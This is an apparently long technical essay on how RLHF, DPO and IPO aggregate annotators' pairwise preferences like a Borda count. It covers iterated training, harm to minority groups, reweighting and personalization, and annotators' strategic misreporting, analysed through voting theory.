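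Shirali and colleagues conclude that, with enough data, ranking responses by DPO's ratio of new to old probability gives the Borda order. In the idealized setting, DPO and RLHF with an unpenalized reward model produce the same policy, so the earlier table of shares describes both. Gölz and colleagues also treat the two as equivalent, and in their analysis RLHF becomes the Borda voting rule once the limit on drift from the reference no longer constrains the policy.

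Identity preference optimization (IPO) also works without a separate reward model, but it drops the Bradley–Terry assumption. It looks for the policy that maximizes

average of P(y, z) − (1/β) · KL(π, reference policy),

with y drawn from the policy π and z from the comparison distribution D. The first term is the average Borda score of the model's responses. As Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, write it, the solution is the earlier policy formula with the Borda score in place of r(y).

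In the worked example the Borda scores are 0.57, 0.60 and 0.33, and a uniform reference gives these shares:

| Method | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF or DPO, β = 1 | 40% | 46% | 14% |
| IPO, β = 1 | 35% | 37% | 28% |
| IPO, β = 4.4 | 40% | 46% | 14% |
| IPO, β = 10 | 40% | 56% | 4% |

Here the methods differ almost entirely in scale, because the fitted rewards happen to be nearly proportional to the Borda scores. Someone who compared the methods at the same β would wrongly conclude that IPO aggregates the votes more gently.

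DPO and IPO behave differently when people agree. Suppose the data for a prompt contain two responses, y and y′, and everyone prefers y, as always happens when there is only one comparison. No finite reward gap minimizes the Bradley–Terry loss, so DPO keeps pushing y′ toward zero probability. The KL term no longer restrains the model, because the reward gap can grow without limit while β stays fixed. In RLHF, an L2 penalty on the reward model can prevent this. IPO needs no such penalty, since a Borda score can't exceed 1. With equal sampling and a uniform reference, a model trained with IPO produces y 62% of the time at β = 1.

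IPO has a weakness of its own, because its result depends on which responses are used for comparison even when the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right. Suppose 70% of people prefer y to y′, and y and y′ beat a poor third response 99% and 97.7% of the time. With a uniform reference and β = 1, RLHF and DPO produce y and y′ in the ratio 70 to 30 under any comparison distribution. If the poor response makes up 90% of the responses drawn for comparison and y and y′ split the rest equally, IPO at β = 10 produces them in the ratio 58 to 42. If the poor response almost never appears, the ratio is 88 to 12. Comparisons with the poor response barely distinguish y from y′, so a larger share of them shrinks the difference in Borda scores.

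Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this effect. Under certain conditions on the preferences, shifting the comparisons toward higher-ranked responses widens the gaps in IPO's policy and makes its output less varied. Their result for DPO is weaker and covers only small changes in sampling.

The policy DPO learns depends on the distribution from which the compared responses are drawn, unless the Bradley–Terry model describes the population exactly. This can be proved by letting two responses make up nearly all the draws, so that the fit must reproduce the population's vote between them. A policy that stayed the same under every distribution would therefore have to match the vote on every pair at once, which is possible only if the model is exact. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) contains a similar theorem for reward models.

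### Collecting new comparisons from the trained model

Developers often repeat the process by asking annotators to compare responses from the newly trained model and then training again, so each trained model supplies the next comparison distribution.

In the worked example, training at β = 1 from a uniform reference reduces c's share from a third to 14%. That is below the one-quarter threshold, so if the developers draw new comparisons from this model, a overtakes b. The new fitted rewards are about 0.18 for a, 0 for b and −1.08 for c. Any β above about 0.37 in the first round would have brought c's share below the threshold.

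What happens next depends on the reference policy. The developers can keep the original one or replace it each round with the model they have just trained. At β = 1, the two choices give these shares:

| Round | Original reference (a, b, c) | Previous model as reference (a, b, c) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40%, 46%, 14% | 40%, 46%, 14% |
| 2 | 47%, 39%, 13% | 48%, 47%, 5% |
| 3 | 46%, 38%, 15% | 58%, 40%, 2% |
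| Eventually | 46%, 39%, 15% | 100%, 0%, 0% |

This calculation relies on all the assumptions of the Borda theorem, plus the assumption that the developers discard the old comparisons each time. If they instead pool equal numbers of old and new comparisons in the second round, *a* is still ahead, but only by about 0.04.

Response a recovers under IPO because it is the majority winner. A majority winner's Borda score is always above one half, which is the average for responses drawn from the comparison distribution. So if the current model both supplies the comparisons and serves as the reference, and β is small enough, the majority winner's share increases every round. This argument doesn't transfer directly to Bradley–Terry rewards, because differences in reward needn't be proportional to differences in Borda score.

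Chen and colleagues prove a related result for a single round. Whenever a majority winner exists and the reference policy is uniform, some comparison distribution leads IPO to give that winner the highest probability. Their proof uses distributions that favor the more popular responses. But no fixed distribution works for every population. For some populations whose majorities form a consistent ranking, the developers' choice of distribution can put the majority winner anywhere from first to second-to-last.

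Their analysis of repeated IPO training shows where the happy ending fails. Let s be the share of compared responses that come from the current model, with the rest from a fixed source. Let α measure how closely the reference follows the current model, from 0 for the original reference to 1 for the latest model. Suppose three responses form a cycle in which each beats the next with probability ½ + m. With a uniform original reference and fixed source, the equal split is a resting point, but the policy oscillates around it instead of settling there if

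α² + m² · β² · s² / 3 > 1.

For a cycle of 60–40 majorities with all comparisons drawn from the current model, the process fails to converge above a β of about 17 if the reference stays fixed, and above about 7.5 if α is 0.9. If the reference is always the latest model, it fails to converge at any β, because the model keeps shifting toward whichever response beats the one it currently favors. A lower β, a more stable reference or more comparisons from a fixed source can each restore convergence, and Chen and colleagues prove that the process converges for any population if these settings are conservative enough.

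When preferences are more orderly, the model may lose variety in its responses. Chen and colleagues call preferences strongly transitive if a response beats one far below it in the ranking at least as often as it beats a closer one, as in the Bradley–Terry model. Under a slightly stricter version of this condition, if training always uses the latest model as the reference, the model eventually puts all its probability on the top response.

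Simulations of both kinds of population tested the theory using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people score responses on several qualities. For each pair in a set of four responses, the simulation picked one quality at random and turned the difference in scores into a win probability. This produced 118 cyclic populations and 4,924 strongly transitive ones. Raising α or β · s increased the average oscillation in the cyclic populations and the concentration in the strongly transitive ones, as the theory predicted.

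The simulation updated four probabilities by formula and trained no language models. Judging each pair by a different quality also helps create cycles, so the 118 cases don't indicate how common cycles are among real annotators. The worked example belongs to neither class, because its majorities form a consistent ranking but a beats c less often than b does, so the preferences aren't strongly transitive. Chen and colleagues cite several studies in which repeated training on fresh comparisons outperformed training on a fixed dataset. These results are compatible with a reversal like the one between a and b, but they aren't evidence that one occurred.

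## What happens to minority preferences

A minority's influence on a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons isn't proportional to its size. Whether its favorite response ranks first depends a lot on how everyone else ranks that response, so a group of 30% can get its favorite ranked first when a group of 49% may not.

### Winning on second choices

With only two responses, the larger group's favorite wins however much is at stake for either group, provided people always choose what they prefer. With three or more, a minority can win if its favorite is the majority's second choice. In the worked example, the 30 annotators who rank the responses b, c, a get their favorite partly because the 60 who rank them a, b, c prefer b to c, and partly because all 40 annotators outside that majority rank a last. If those 40 instead ranked the responses b, a, c, then a would win 80% of its comparisons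 and b only 70%, so the majority's favorite would come first.

A minority's favorite response can't rank first if everyone else ranks it last. It wins every comparison that the minority judges and loses all the others, so its average win rate equals the minority's share, which is below half, however many responses there are. Some other response must win at least half its comparisons and therefore rank higher.

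### A response that nobody favors

A compromise can also win without being anyone's favorite. Suppose a share m of annotators, at least half, ranks four responses a, b, d, c, and the rest rank them c, b, d, a. Each group's favorite is the other's last choice, and both groups rank b second. If developers compare all pairs equally often, the average win rates are:

| Response | Without d | With d |
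|---|---|---|
| a | m | m |
| b | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| c | 1 − m | 1 − m |
| d | – | 1/3 |

Without d, the larger group always wins. With d, the compromise b comes first exactly when m is below two thirds.

Response d changes the outcome because everyone prefers b to d, while only the majority prefers a to d. Adding d therefore raises b's average win rate and leaves a's unchanged. A response everyone ranked last wouldn't have this effect, because a and b would both always beat it. An added response helps b against a when the minority ranks it below b but above a.

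More responses like d help the compromise further. With n of them, b's average win rate is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so eight are enough for b to tie with the favorite of a 90% majority. Sampling d more often also helps b. At m = 60%, b overtakes a once developers sample d more than half as often as they sample each of a and b. Whether the minority gets its second choice or its last can thus depend on how many mediocre responses the language model happened to produce.

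### The college admissions chatbot

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college admissions chatbot. Most of its customers are well off and mildly annoyed by information about the Pell Grant, so training on their answers teaches the chatbot to give less of it. This slightly improves the service for most students but seriously harms the low-income minority who need the information to work out how to afford college.

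Suppose, as before, that 80% of the customers are well off, and that reading about the grant instead of campus visits lowers the utility of each well-off customer by 1 unit. The Pell Grant response then has the higher average utility if it gives each low-income student more than 4 extra units. But its fitted reward is 1.39 lower whether those students gain 5 units or 5,000. If the reference policy gives the two responses equally often, a policy trained at an optimization strength of β = 1 gives the Pell Grant response 20% of the time. Raising β to 3, which weakens the KL penalty to a third, cuts this to 1.5%.

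Adding a compromise, such as a response about campus visits that briefly mentions the grant, might not help. If both groups rank it second of three, it wins half its comparisons, while the response about campus visits wins 80%. The compromise would come first only if the comparisons also included at least four responses like d.

Giving more weight to people with more at stake risks catering to the most extreme preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues warned. Suppose 5% of users would gain 100 units each from a response that incites hatred, and everyone else would lose 5. The hateful response has the higher average utility, by 0.25 units per person, but loses the Borda count 95 to 5. The same compression of extreme utilities that hurts low-income students is protective here, and the two cases can't be distinguished from the comparisons.

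### Groups missing from the annotator pool

Sampling error is a second cause of harm in the admissions example. The company's customers are richer than students in general, so low-income students have fewer votes than their numbers would justify. This problem is separate from the aggregation rule, and fixing one doesn't fix the other. If 40% of the students who might use the chatbot have low incomes, a representative pool would still vote 60 to 40 against the Pell Grant response. With two responses, better sampling changes the result only if the underrepresented group is a majority of those students.

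With more responses, small errors in the makeup of the annotator pool can change which response wins. In the worked example, suppose the population splits 60–30–10 but the annotator pool splits 64–26–10. Response a then wins 64% of its comparisons and b wins 63%, so undercounting the second group by four percentage points drops b from first place to second.

Groups can also lose influence because their members judge fewer pairs. The usual loss weights every comparison equally, so an annotator who judges 500 pairs has 50 times the weight of one who judges 10.

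*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes a representative pool of annotators from a diverse one, which contains a wide range of relevant differences whatever their proportions. Which kind developers need depends on why they consult annotators. If annotators merely extend the designers' own judgment, complaints about representation are misplaced. If they supply evidence about what is good or harmful, diversity is useful because it adds evidence. If they have authority to decide on behalf of the public, representation is a matter of fairness, and there may be a case for giving small groups more influence than is proportional to their size.

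Developers who replace annotators with a language model can overlook the same problem. *AltRA-Test* (2026) presents a test of whether a model can stand in for human annotators and applies it to DICES-350, a dataset of safety ratings for chatbot conversations. Four models passed when the test drew its human panels from the whole pool, but only one of them passed within each of 13 demographic groups. Two of the others failed only among Latinx annotators, and the third failed in three groups, including that one. The failures are weak evidence of bias in any particular model, because all of them were narrow and some groups supplied as few as seven ratings per conversation. But they illustrate how a pooled test can average out a mismatch with one group.

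According to *AltRA-Test*, choosing panels whose members give varied answers doesn't solve this, because varied answers may reflect a minority view or noise. The test needs labels that identify the groups.

### Reweighting annotators

If developers know their annotators' demographics, they can give more weight to groups that the pool under-represents. In the 64–26–10 pool, multiplying each vote from the first group by 60/64 and each vote from the second by 30/26 restores the population's win probabilities and puts b back in first place. The fit still ranks responses by Borda score, but the scores now reflect each group's share of the population instead of its share of the pool.

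Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, adapted the procedure that citizens' assemblies use to choose members, a lottery subject to demographic quotas. They used PRISM, which records annotators' demographics, and set quotas on seven attributes to match US adults. One version draws a panel of 145 annotators and trains only on the panel's 5,737 comparisons. The other keeps all 1,394 annotators and 57,750 comparisons, and weights each annotator by their chance of being drawn. Both versions also adjust for how many comparisons each person made.

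The researchers trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with DPO on each version of the data. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then ranked the models' answers to 3,000 questions by how well they followed a 75-clause constitution that about 1,000 US adults had proposed and voted on. The panel model beat the model trained on all the unweighted data 61.8% of the time, and the model trained on weighted data beat that same unweighted model 52.0% of the time.

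Representation does not easily explain the difference between those two figures. Sana and colleagues prove that the weighted loss equals the panel loss averaged over all the panels the lottery might draw, so both versions target the same electorate. But every model trained for the same number of steps, which took the panel model through its comparisons about 20 times and the others through theirs about twice. When the researchers cut the panel model's training to about 12 passes, still far more than the others had, the models stayed in the same order and the gaps shrank modestly. The single panel they drew may also have been unusually favorable by chance.

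The 52.0% figure is therefore the better estimate of what reweighting achieves, though the baseline lacked both the demographic weights and the adjustment for prolific annotators. Neither figure measures whether any particular minority was better off, because the judge scored agreement with one constitution, not each group's satisfaction. The match to the US public was also partial, since only 56 of the 145 panel members came from PRISM's US sample.

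Reweighting requires demographic records, which few preference datasets contain and which raise privacy concerns. Reweighting also makes the data less informative. If a group makes up 5% of the annotators but 20% of the population, each of its votes needs about five times the weight of anyone else's. By the standard formula for weighted samples, 10,000 such comparisons carry about as much information as 6,800 unweighted ones. Reweighting cannot recover the views of a group with no annotators, and a group that is a minority in the population is still a minority after reweighting.

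### What pooling costs a group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, tried to measure the loss to a group that really is a minority. They compare the best policy for that group with the policy trained on the pooled reward, scoring both by the group's own reward. For linear rewards, they give a lower bound on the difference that is proportional to

ε · (1 − η),

where η is the group's share of the population and ε measures how much more distinctive its preferences are than any other group's. The bound therefore rises as the group becomes smaller or more unusual. (Their proof sketch squares the difference in rewards, which suggests that both factors should be squared too. The direction of the result would be the same.)

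They call this an impossibility result for training with a single reward. The name is a little strong, because whenever groups disagree, any shared policy must fall short of the best policy for at least one of them. The bound also doesn't distinguish minorities whose favorite response wins from those whose favorite loses. The 30 annotators in the worked example get their favorite response, but the pooled policy isn't the best one for them because it gives response a more often than response c.

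Their small experiment used GPT-2 and movie reviews. Of the simulated annotators, 80% preferred positive text and 20% preferred short text. A model trained on the pooled reward wrote very positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted. Borda aggregation alone doesn't readily explain the extra length. The majority hardly cared about length, so its votes on length should roughly cancel, and the minority's votes should give short text at least a small advantage. The imbalance may have come from how the network learned the reward or from the later policy training.

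Their experiments with a larger model fit the voting account better. GPT-4 played two groups of users with different preferences, and the researchers varied the groups' relative sizes in the reward model's training data. The reward model then predicted each group's choices with this accuracy:

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
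| 2 : 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 : 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 : 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Most of the minority's loss in accuracy occurred between equal groups and a ratio of 2 to 1. We would expect this from two-way votes, because even a modest majority decides every pair on which the groups disagree. Making the majority another five times larger lowered the minority's accuracy by only seven more points.

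Chakraborty and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter language model Tulu 2 on these rewards. GPT-4 compared the trained model's answers with the original model's, judging by the second group's preferences. It chose the trained model's answers 52% of the time when the groups were equal in size, but only 44% to 48% of the time when the second group was a minority, so by that group's standards training had made the model slightly worse. The test used only 50 prompts, too few to read much into differences of a few points.

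### Separate reward models

To remedy this, *MaxMin-RLHF* fits a separate reward model to each group instead of pooling comparisons across groups. It starts with several reward models and assigns each annotator to the one that best predicts that person's choices. It then refits each model to its annotators' comparisons and repeats these two steps. In the simulations, all the users were in the correct group after four rounds. Under the theorem's usual assumptions, each reward model performs a Borda count within one group, and a second rule has to combine the groups.

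For that second rule, Chakraborty and colleagues use max-min, which optimizes the policy for whichever group is worst off. In the experiment above, it achieved win rates of 57.5% and 60% for the two groups.

Max-min can give a very small group control of the outcome. In the example from the discussion of average utility, the 60 annotators value responses a, b and c at 10, 3 and 2; the 30 value them at 0, 3 and 2; and the 10 value them at 0, 1 and 2. Max-min chooses c because it is the only response worth at least 2 to everyone. But c has the lowest average utility and the lowest Borda score, and only the 10 rank it first.

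That choice also depends on the zero point of each group's utilities, which comparisons don't determine. If we add 2 to each of the values for the 10 annotators, all their choices stay the same, but max-min switches to b, which is now worth 3 to everyone. A developer who fits a separate Bradley–Terry reward for each group has to decide how to align the groups' zero points, and that decision can determine which group counts as worst off.

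Training a separate reward model for each group also leaves less data for each model. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) finds that when minority annotators are scarce, MaxMin-RLHF uses data inefficiently and serves both groups poorly. Its alternative learns traits that the groups have in common and uses them to improve the estimates for each group, so it pools some features across groups but not the final scores.

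The clustering step needs several answers from each annotator, and the number of groups must be fixed in advance. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) proposes a method that requires neither the number of groups nor membership labels. It treats conflicting preferences as separate objectives and searches for a varied set of reward functions, none of which can be improved on one objective without getting worse on another. Someone still has to decide which trade-off the deployed model should make.

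### Giving each group a share

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the pooled comparisons but aims for a model that gives each response about as often as people rank it first, instead of seeking a single best response. In the worked example, the model would give responses a, b and c 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, respectively.

A response's lowest win probability against any rival is an upper limit on the share of people who rank it first, though win probabilities don't determine the exact share. If only 40% of people prefer b to a, for example, no more than 40% can rank b first. Kim and colleagues set the policy in proportion to these limits. The limits for a, b and c are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, so the policy chooses them 55%, 36% and 9% of the time.

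The approximation is worse when a compromise is available. In the four-response case with m = 60%, the shares are 43% for a, 29% each for b and c, and none for d. Nobody ranks b first, and the 40% who want c see it only 29% of the time. Kim and colleagues prove that with M responses, no method that uses only win probabilities can guarantee each group more than 2/M of its proportional share, which is a tenth when there are 20 responses.

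They tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, sampling 100,000 comparisons in each run. They measured how often people preferred each policy's choice to a random film, and how close the worst-served group came to its proportional share. RLHF without a KL term scored 77.8% on the first measure and zero on the second, as does any policy that never recommends some group's favorite. The proportional policy scored 0.49 on the second measure, meaning the worst-served group saw its favorite about half as often as its size would warrant, but it scored only 59.9% on the first, losing most of RLHF's advantage over random choice.

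Results for language models were mixed. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on simulated people's favorite colors. The proportional policy beat the original model 62% of the time, compared with 86% for DPO, and its worst-served color still received only 9% of its fair share. On general instructions, with GPT-4.1 supplying the preferences, the method's win rate was within one percentage point of DPO's. Its proportionality score was clearly higher than DPO's for preferences about style (0.50 against 0.38) but barely higher for preferences about expertise (0.14 against 0.13). Kim and colleagues report that the method needs about as much computation as RLHF and more than DPO.

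The proportional policy also doesn't match responses to the people who want them. The admissions chatbot would give the Pell Grant response 20% of the time, but to students at random, so a low-income student would still hear about campus visits four times out of five. Suppose low-income students get 10 more units of utility from the Pell Grant response than from the campus visit response, and other students get 1 less. Compared with always discussing campus visits, the proportional policy raises average utility by 0.24, always discussing the grant raises it by 1.2, and giving each student the response they prefer raises it by 2.

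### Personalization

Personalized reward models are designed to achieve that last result. Their input includes information about the user that would otherwise be hidden context, so one user's score for a response need not average in everyone else's. In the admissions example, the chatbot would have to learn or infer a student's income, which some students may not want to disclose.

Sharing parameters can bring back the majority's influence. According to *PAFO* (2026), a personalized reward model trained on everyone's data still tends to learn the majority's preferences, because the majority supplies most of the comparisons. *PAFO* proposes training the model further on comparisons from the minority, which requires group labels during training.

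Modeling each person as a mixture of a few shared reward functions takes less data, because only a few weights have to be estimated for a new user. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, cites evidence that ten comparisons can be enough to estimate them. The model will still fit people poorly if the shared functions don't capture their preferences, and these people are likely to have few comparisons in the original data.

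Personalization also removes the majority's check on dangerous preferences. The 5% who want the hateful response would get it, because the preferences of the other 95% would no longer affect what those users see.

Some decisions, such as whether an online forum should remove a post, need one answer for everybody. For these, Freedman uses personalized reward models as a jury. Each model ranks the candidate responses, and an explicit voting rule that people can inspect and change picks the winner. Her main choice is instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the response with the fewest first-choice votes. Adding copies of a response can't distort the result. In tests with simulated annotators from different centuries, both the makeup of the jury and the voting rule substantially affected the outcome.

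An explicit rule isn't necessarily better for minorities than the Borda count. If more than half the jurors rank a response first, instant-runoff voting always elects it. In the worked example it elects a, the last choice of the 30 annotators whose favorite won under pooled training.

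## How annotators and data suppliers can manipulate the result

When all annotators answer truthfully in the worked example, the reward model ranks response b first, even though 60 of them like response a best. Those 60 can reverse that ranking by lying about a comparison that doesn't involve a.

### Lying about the weaker rival

Adding each response's win probabilities against its two rivals gives 1.20 for a, 1.30 for b and 0.50 for c. Suppose 11 of the 60 falsely answer that c beats b and tell the truth otherwise. The win probability of b over c falls from 0.90 to 0.79, so b's sum falls to 1.19 and a comes first. (Ten liars would produce a tie.)

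The lie works because a win over c adds as much to b's score as a win over a. The 60 already choose a over b, so they can't lower b's score further in that comparison. But their honest answers also give b a win over c, and by choosing c over b instead, they can remove that win without lowering a's score. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that reward modeling creates the same incentive as Borda elections, and cite Michael Dummett's 1998 work on the voting rule.

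Annotators also have more freedom than voters, because their pairwise answers don't have to form a ranking. With five responses, someone who favors a could say that b beats c, c beats d, d beats e, and e beats b, which no ranked ballot could express. This takes one win from b and gives it to e, the weakest response, where it is least likely to create a new rival for a.

The liars do pay something, since c gains whatever b loses and they like c least. Suppose they value a, b and c at 10, 3 and 2, as before, and the reference policy is uniform. The average value of the trained model's responses to each of the 60 is then:

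| Who lies | Summed wins (a, b, c) | Value at β = 1 | Value at β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.20, 1.30, 0.50 | 5.64 | 4.32 |
| 11 of the 60 | 1.20, 1.19, 0.61 | 5.71 | 6.74 |
| All 60 | 1.20, 0.70, 1.10 | 5.58 | 8.38 |

With weak optimization, lying barely helps, and if all 60 lie they end up slightly worse off because the model outputs c more often. Lying has a much larger effect under strong optimization, because the ranking matters much more.

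A successful lie can raise or lower average utility. With these values, a has an average utility of 6 and b only 2.8, so the liars move the model toward the better response. If the liars valued a at 4, its average would be 2.4, and the same lie would make the outcome worse.

### When both sides lie

The 10 annotators who rank the responses c, b, a can counter this by falsely saying that b beats c, because they would rather see b win than a. If all 10 do this, the first group needs 21 liars instead of 11.

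Retaliation can also produce a result that almost nobody wants. Suppose 49 annotators rank three responses x, y, z, another 46 rank them y, x, z, and the remaining 5 rank them z, x, y. If everyone is honest, x wins. Nine of the 46 can make y win by saying that z beats x, and the 49 can defend x by saying that z beats y. If everyone in both groups lies, the sums are:

| Response | Honest answers | Both large groups lie |
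|---|---|---|
| x | 1.49 | 1.03 |
| y | 1.41 | 0.92 |
| z | 0.10 | 1.05 |

Response z now comes first, although 95% of the annotators consider it the worst.

### What a manipulator has to know

A manipulator first has to identify the main rival to the option they favor. In the worked example, someone who mistook c for a's main rival would gain nothing by lying in b's favor.

They also need to know roughly how often the developers sample each response. Eleven liars are enough when the developers sample all three responses equally. If c makes up 30% of the draws, seven are enough, but if it makes up half, 21 are needed. If c makes up less than a quarter, a wins without any lies.

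*Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information* (Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit, 2024) tested how much information strategic voting requires by training more than 100,000 small neural networks to vote in simulated elections with 5 to 21 voters and three to six candidates. Each network received one voter's utilities and partial information about the other votes, then chose a ballot. Under the Borda count, networks could gain by voting strategically when given only the winner of each head-to-head majority contest, and they gained more when given the margins. Being given only the number of first choices for each candidate was barely useful with six candidates.

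Instant-runoff voting was much harder for the networks to manipulate with limited information, although a voter who knew every ballot could often exploit it. The most resistant rules overall were Minimax (also called maximin) and Split Cycle, which discards the weakest victory in every majority cycle. These results concern a single voter misreporting preferences in a committee. Holliday and colleagues note that one voter can almost never change the outcome when thousands vote.

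Preference datasets sometimes contain many comparisons from few annotators. In the worked example, the lie works only if more than a tenth of people tell it, so it takes 11 people out of 100 or 1,001 out of 10,000. If 40 contractors, the number hired for InstructGPT, shared the work equally, five would be enough, because they could supply more than a tenth of the comparisons between b and c.

Random assignment makes coordination harder. If each of the 100 annotators judges one randomly chosen pair, only about 20 of the 60 see b against c. The required share of willing liars stays about the same, because that pair also gets fewer honest answers, but most of the annotators willing to lie are never assigned it. With about 33 answers per pair, sampling error is 5 to 9 percentage points, so a 10-point shift may not decide the result.

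When each response appears in only one comparison, a liar can't lower a particular response's score by repeatedly ranking it low, so they have to target a type of response. Someone who prefers blunt answers to diplomatic ones could falsely rank diplomatic answers below rambling ones whenever they compare the two. One such lie has little effect among thousands of comparisons. But the reward model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a consistent campaign could lower the rewards of diplomatic answers even on prompts that none of the liars saw.

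### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Borda reportedly said that his method was "intended for only honest men." Other voting rules are also vulnerable to dishonest voting, though not always to the same degree. A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that if voters may hold any ranking, and at least three candidates can win, the only strategyproof way to choose a single winner from the ballots is to always follow the same voter's ranking.

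So replacing Borda with a majority-based rule can't remove every incentive to lie. It does remove the one in the worked example, since a is already the majority winner and only its supporters could change that. The theorem doesn't apply when there are only two responses. Majority vote is then strategyproof, because a false answer can only help the response the annotator likes less.

Gibbard also extended the theorem to rules that use chance. A strategyproof rule must then be a random mixture of rules that follow one voter and rules that only choose between two fixed candidates. One such mixture is random dictatorship, which draws a voter at random and picks that person's favorite. In the worked example, it gives an average utility of 4.64, compared with 6 for candidate a and 2.8 for candidate b, which wins the Borda count when everyone votes honestly.

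### When honest answers are best under pooled training

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves an apparently contrary result, that ordinary pooled training can be strategyproof. In its setting, a deployed model repeatedly chooses between two options, and picks y over y′ with the fitted probability σ(r(y) − r(y′)) instead of always picking the one with the higher reward. The proof also assumes that annotators always choose the option they prefer, that utilities are linear in known features, and that the model faces the same mix of choices in deployment as in training.

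In the worked example, lying hurts the liars if the model chooses between a random pair of responses each time. It then picks each response in proportion to its summed wins, so with honest answers it picks a 40% of the time, b 43% and c 17%. The 11 false answers leave a at 40% and move about 4 percentage points from b to c, which the liars like less than b.

Under these conditions, pooled training has the same average effect on people's welfare as answering each question by drawing an annotator at random and following their choice. Annotators have an incentive to lie about b and c when developers train the model to seek high reward, because b's lead over a then matters in itself. When people answer with noise, pooled training still matches the random draw, but honesty is no longer the best strategy. Someone who would honestly choose their preferred option 73% of the time could gain by choosing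 it every time.

Wojtowicz and colleagues describe a wider family of strategyproof methods, called voting by issues. For each choice the model may face, the developers record only which side each person prefers, so exaggerating the strength of a preference doesn't help. The developers then combine the votes using a rule under which extra support never hurts a side.

The methods also harm minorities with a lot at stake, because they ignore how strong preferences are. Suppose 95% of people value y at 0.01 and y′ at 0, while the other 5% value y′ at 10 and y at 0. Random dictatorship gives about one fifteenth of the average utility of always choosing y′. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this loss can be arbitrarily large. The calculated loss was limited on four datasets of people's actual choices, which covered kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model responses.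 In the kidney and food datasets, people mostly disagreed about how much something mattered, and seldom about whether it counted for or against an option.

### Separate rewards and strategic annotators

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) considers a setting where developers know which annotator gave each answer. Each of k annotators has their own reward, a weighted sum of d known features, and judges n fixed pairs. An honest annotator's answers follow a Bradley–Terry model with that reward. A strategic annotator answers as if they had a different reward, chosen to move the final policy in their favor. The developers want the policy with the highest average utility.

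Suppose two annotators judge responses p and q. The first cares only about feature 1 and the second only about feature 2, each with a weight of 1. Response p has ½ of each feature, while q has ¾ of feature 1 and none of feature 2. A method that fits a reward for each annotator and adds the two chooses p, because p totals 1 and q totals ¾. If the first annotator pretends to dislike feature 2 as much as the second likes it, the weights on feature 2 cancel, the method chooses q, and the first annotator's utility rises from ½ to ¾. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that MaxMin-RLHF, which protects the worst-off group, can be manipulated with a similar lie.

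They also prove that one strategic annotator can make the policy almost arbitrarily bad. Suppose nine annotators value p at 1 and q at 0, while a tenth values q at 0.01 and p at 0. If the tenth answers as though q were worth 10, the fitted rewards add up to 9 for p and 10 for q. The policy moves to q, and average utility falls from 0.9 to 0.001.

This result applies to methods that add up separately fitted rewards, where one person can appear to care enormously about the outcome. In a pooled fit, the tenth annotator supplies only a tenth of the comparisons. Suppose the tenth never chooses p and the other nine choose it 73% of the time, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts for a reward gap of 1. Then p still wins 66% of all comparisons and keeps the higher reward. Pooling limits how far anyone can exaggerate because it loses information about how much people care.

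### The cost of strategyproofness

Kleine Buening and colleagues use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to prove that, with k annotators, any strategyproof method can deliver as little as 1/k of the attainable average utility. Their proof turns an election into a preference-training problem in which each annotator values their first choice at 1, their second at just under 1 and everything else at almost nothing. If everyone has a different favorite but the same second choice, that second choice is worth nearly 1 to everyone. A method that follows one annotator, even one drawn at random, picks a response that only that annotator values. With ten annotators, it delivers about a tenth of the utility that the shared second choice would. A Borda count of honest answers would choose the shared second choice, but strategic annotators can defeat this kind of compromise by misreporting their preferences.

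Their own method avoids this limit by assuming more about the problem. It fits a reward to each annotator and takes the median weight for each feature. Suppose five annotators give a feature weights of −1, 0.2, 0.5, 1 and 4. The average is 0.94 and the median is 0.5. If the last annotator reports a weight of 400 instead, the average rises to about 80 but the median stays at 0.5. An annotator can shift the median only by reporting a weight on the other side of it, which moves the median away from the weight they want.

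Because the fitted weights contain errors, the method scores each policy by its lowest value across all the sets of weights that are plausible given the data, then selects the policy with the highest score. Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore call it the Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates). It is only approximately strategyproof, but the possible gain from lying shrinks in proportion to √(d/n) as each annotator judges more pairs, provided those pairs cover all the policies that a lie could produce.

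The guarantee requires that a policy can adjust each feature independently of the others, which is often not possible in language-model responses. A more helpful answer to a dangerous request is usually also more harmful, so an annotator might gain by misreporting one feature to influence the other.

The price in accuracy has two parts. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the loss in average utility is at most

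√(d/k) + k · √(d/n), plus a dependence on how well the comparisons cover the best policy.

The second term comes from estimating every annotator's reward separately, and it grows with the number of annotators. With 10 features and 100 annotators, the first term is about 0.32. Each annotator would have to make a million comparisons to bring the second term down to the same size. This is an upper bound, so the method may need far fewer, but PRISM has only about 41 comparisons per person.

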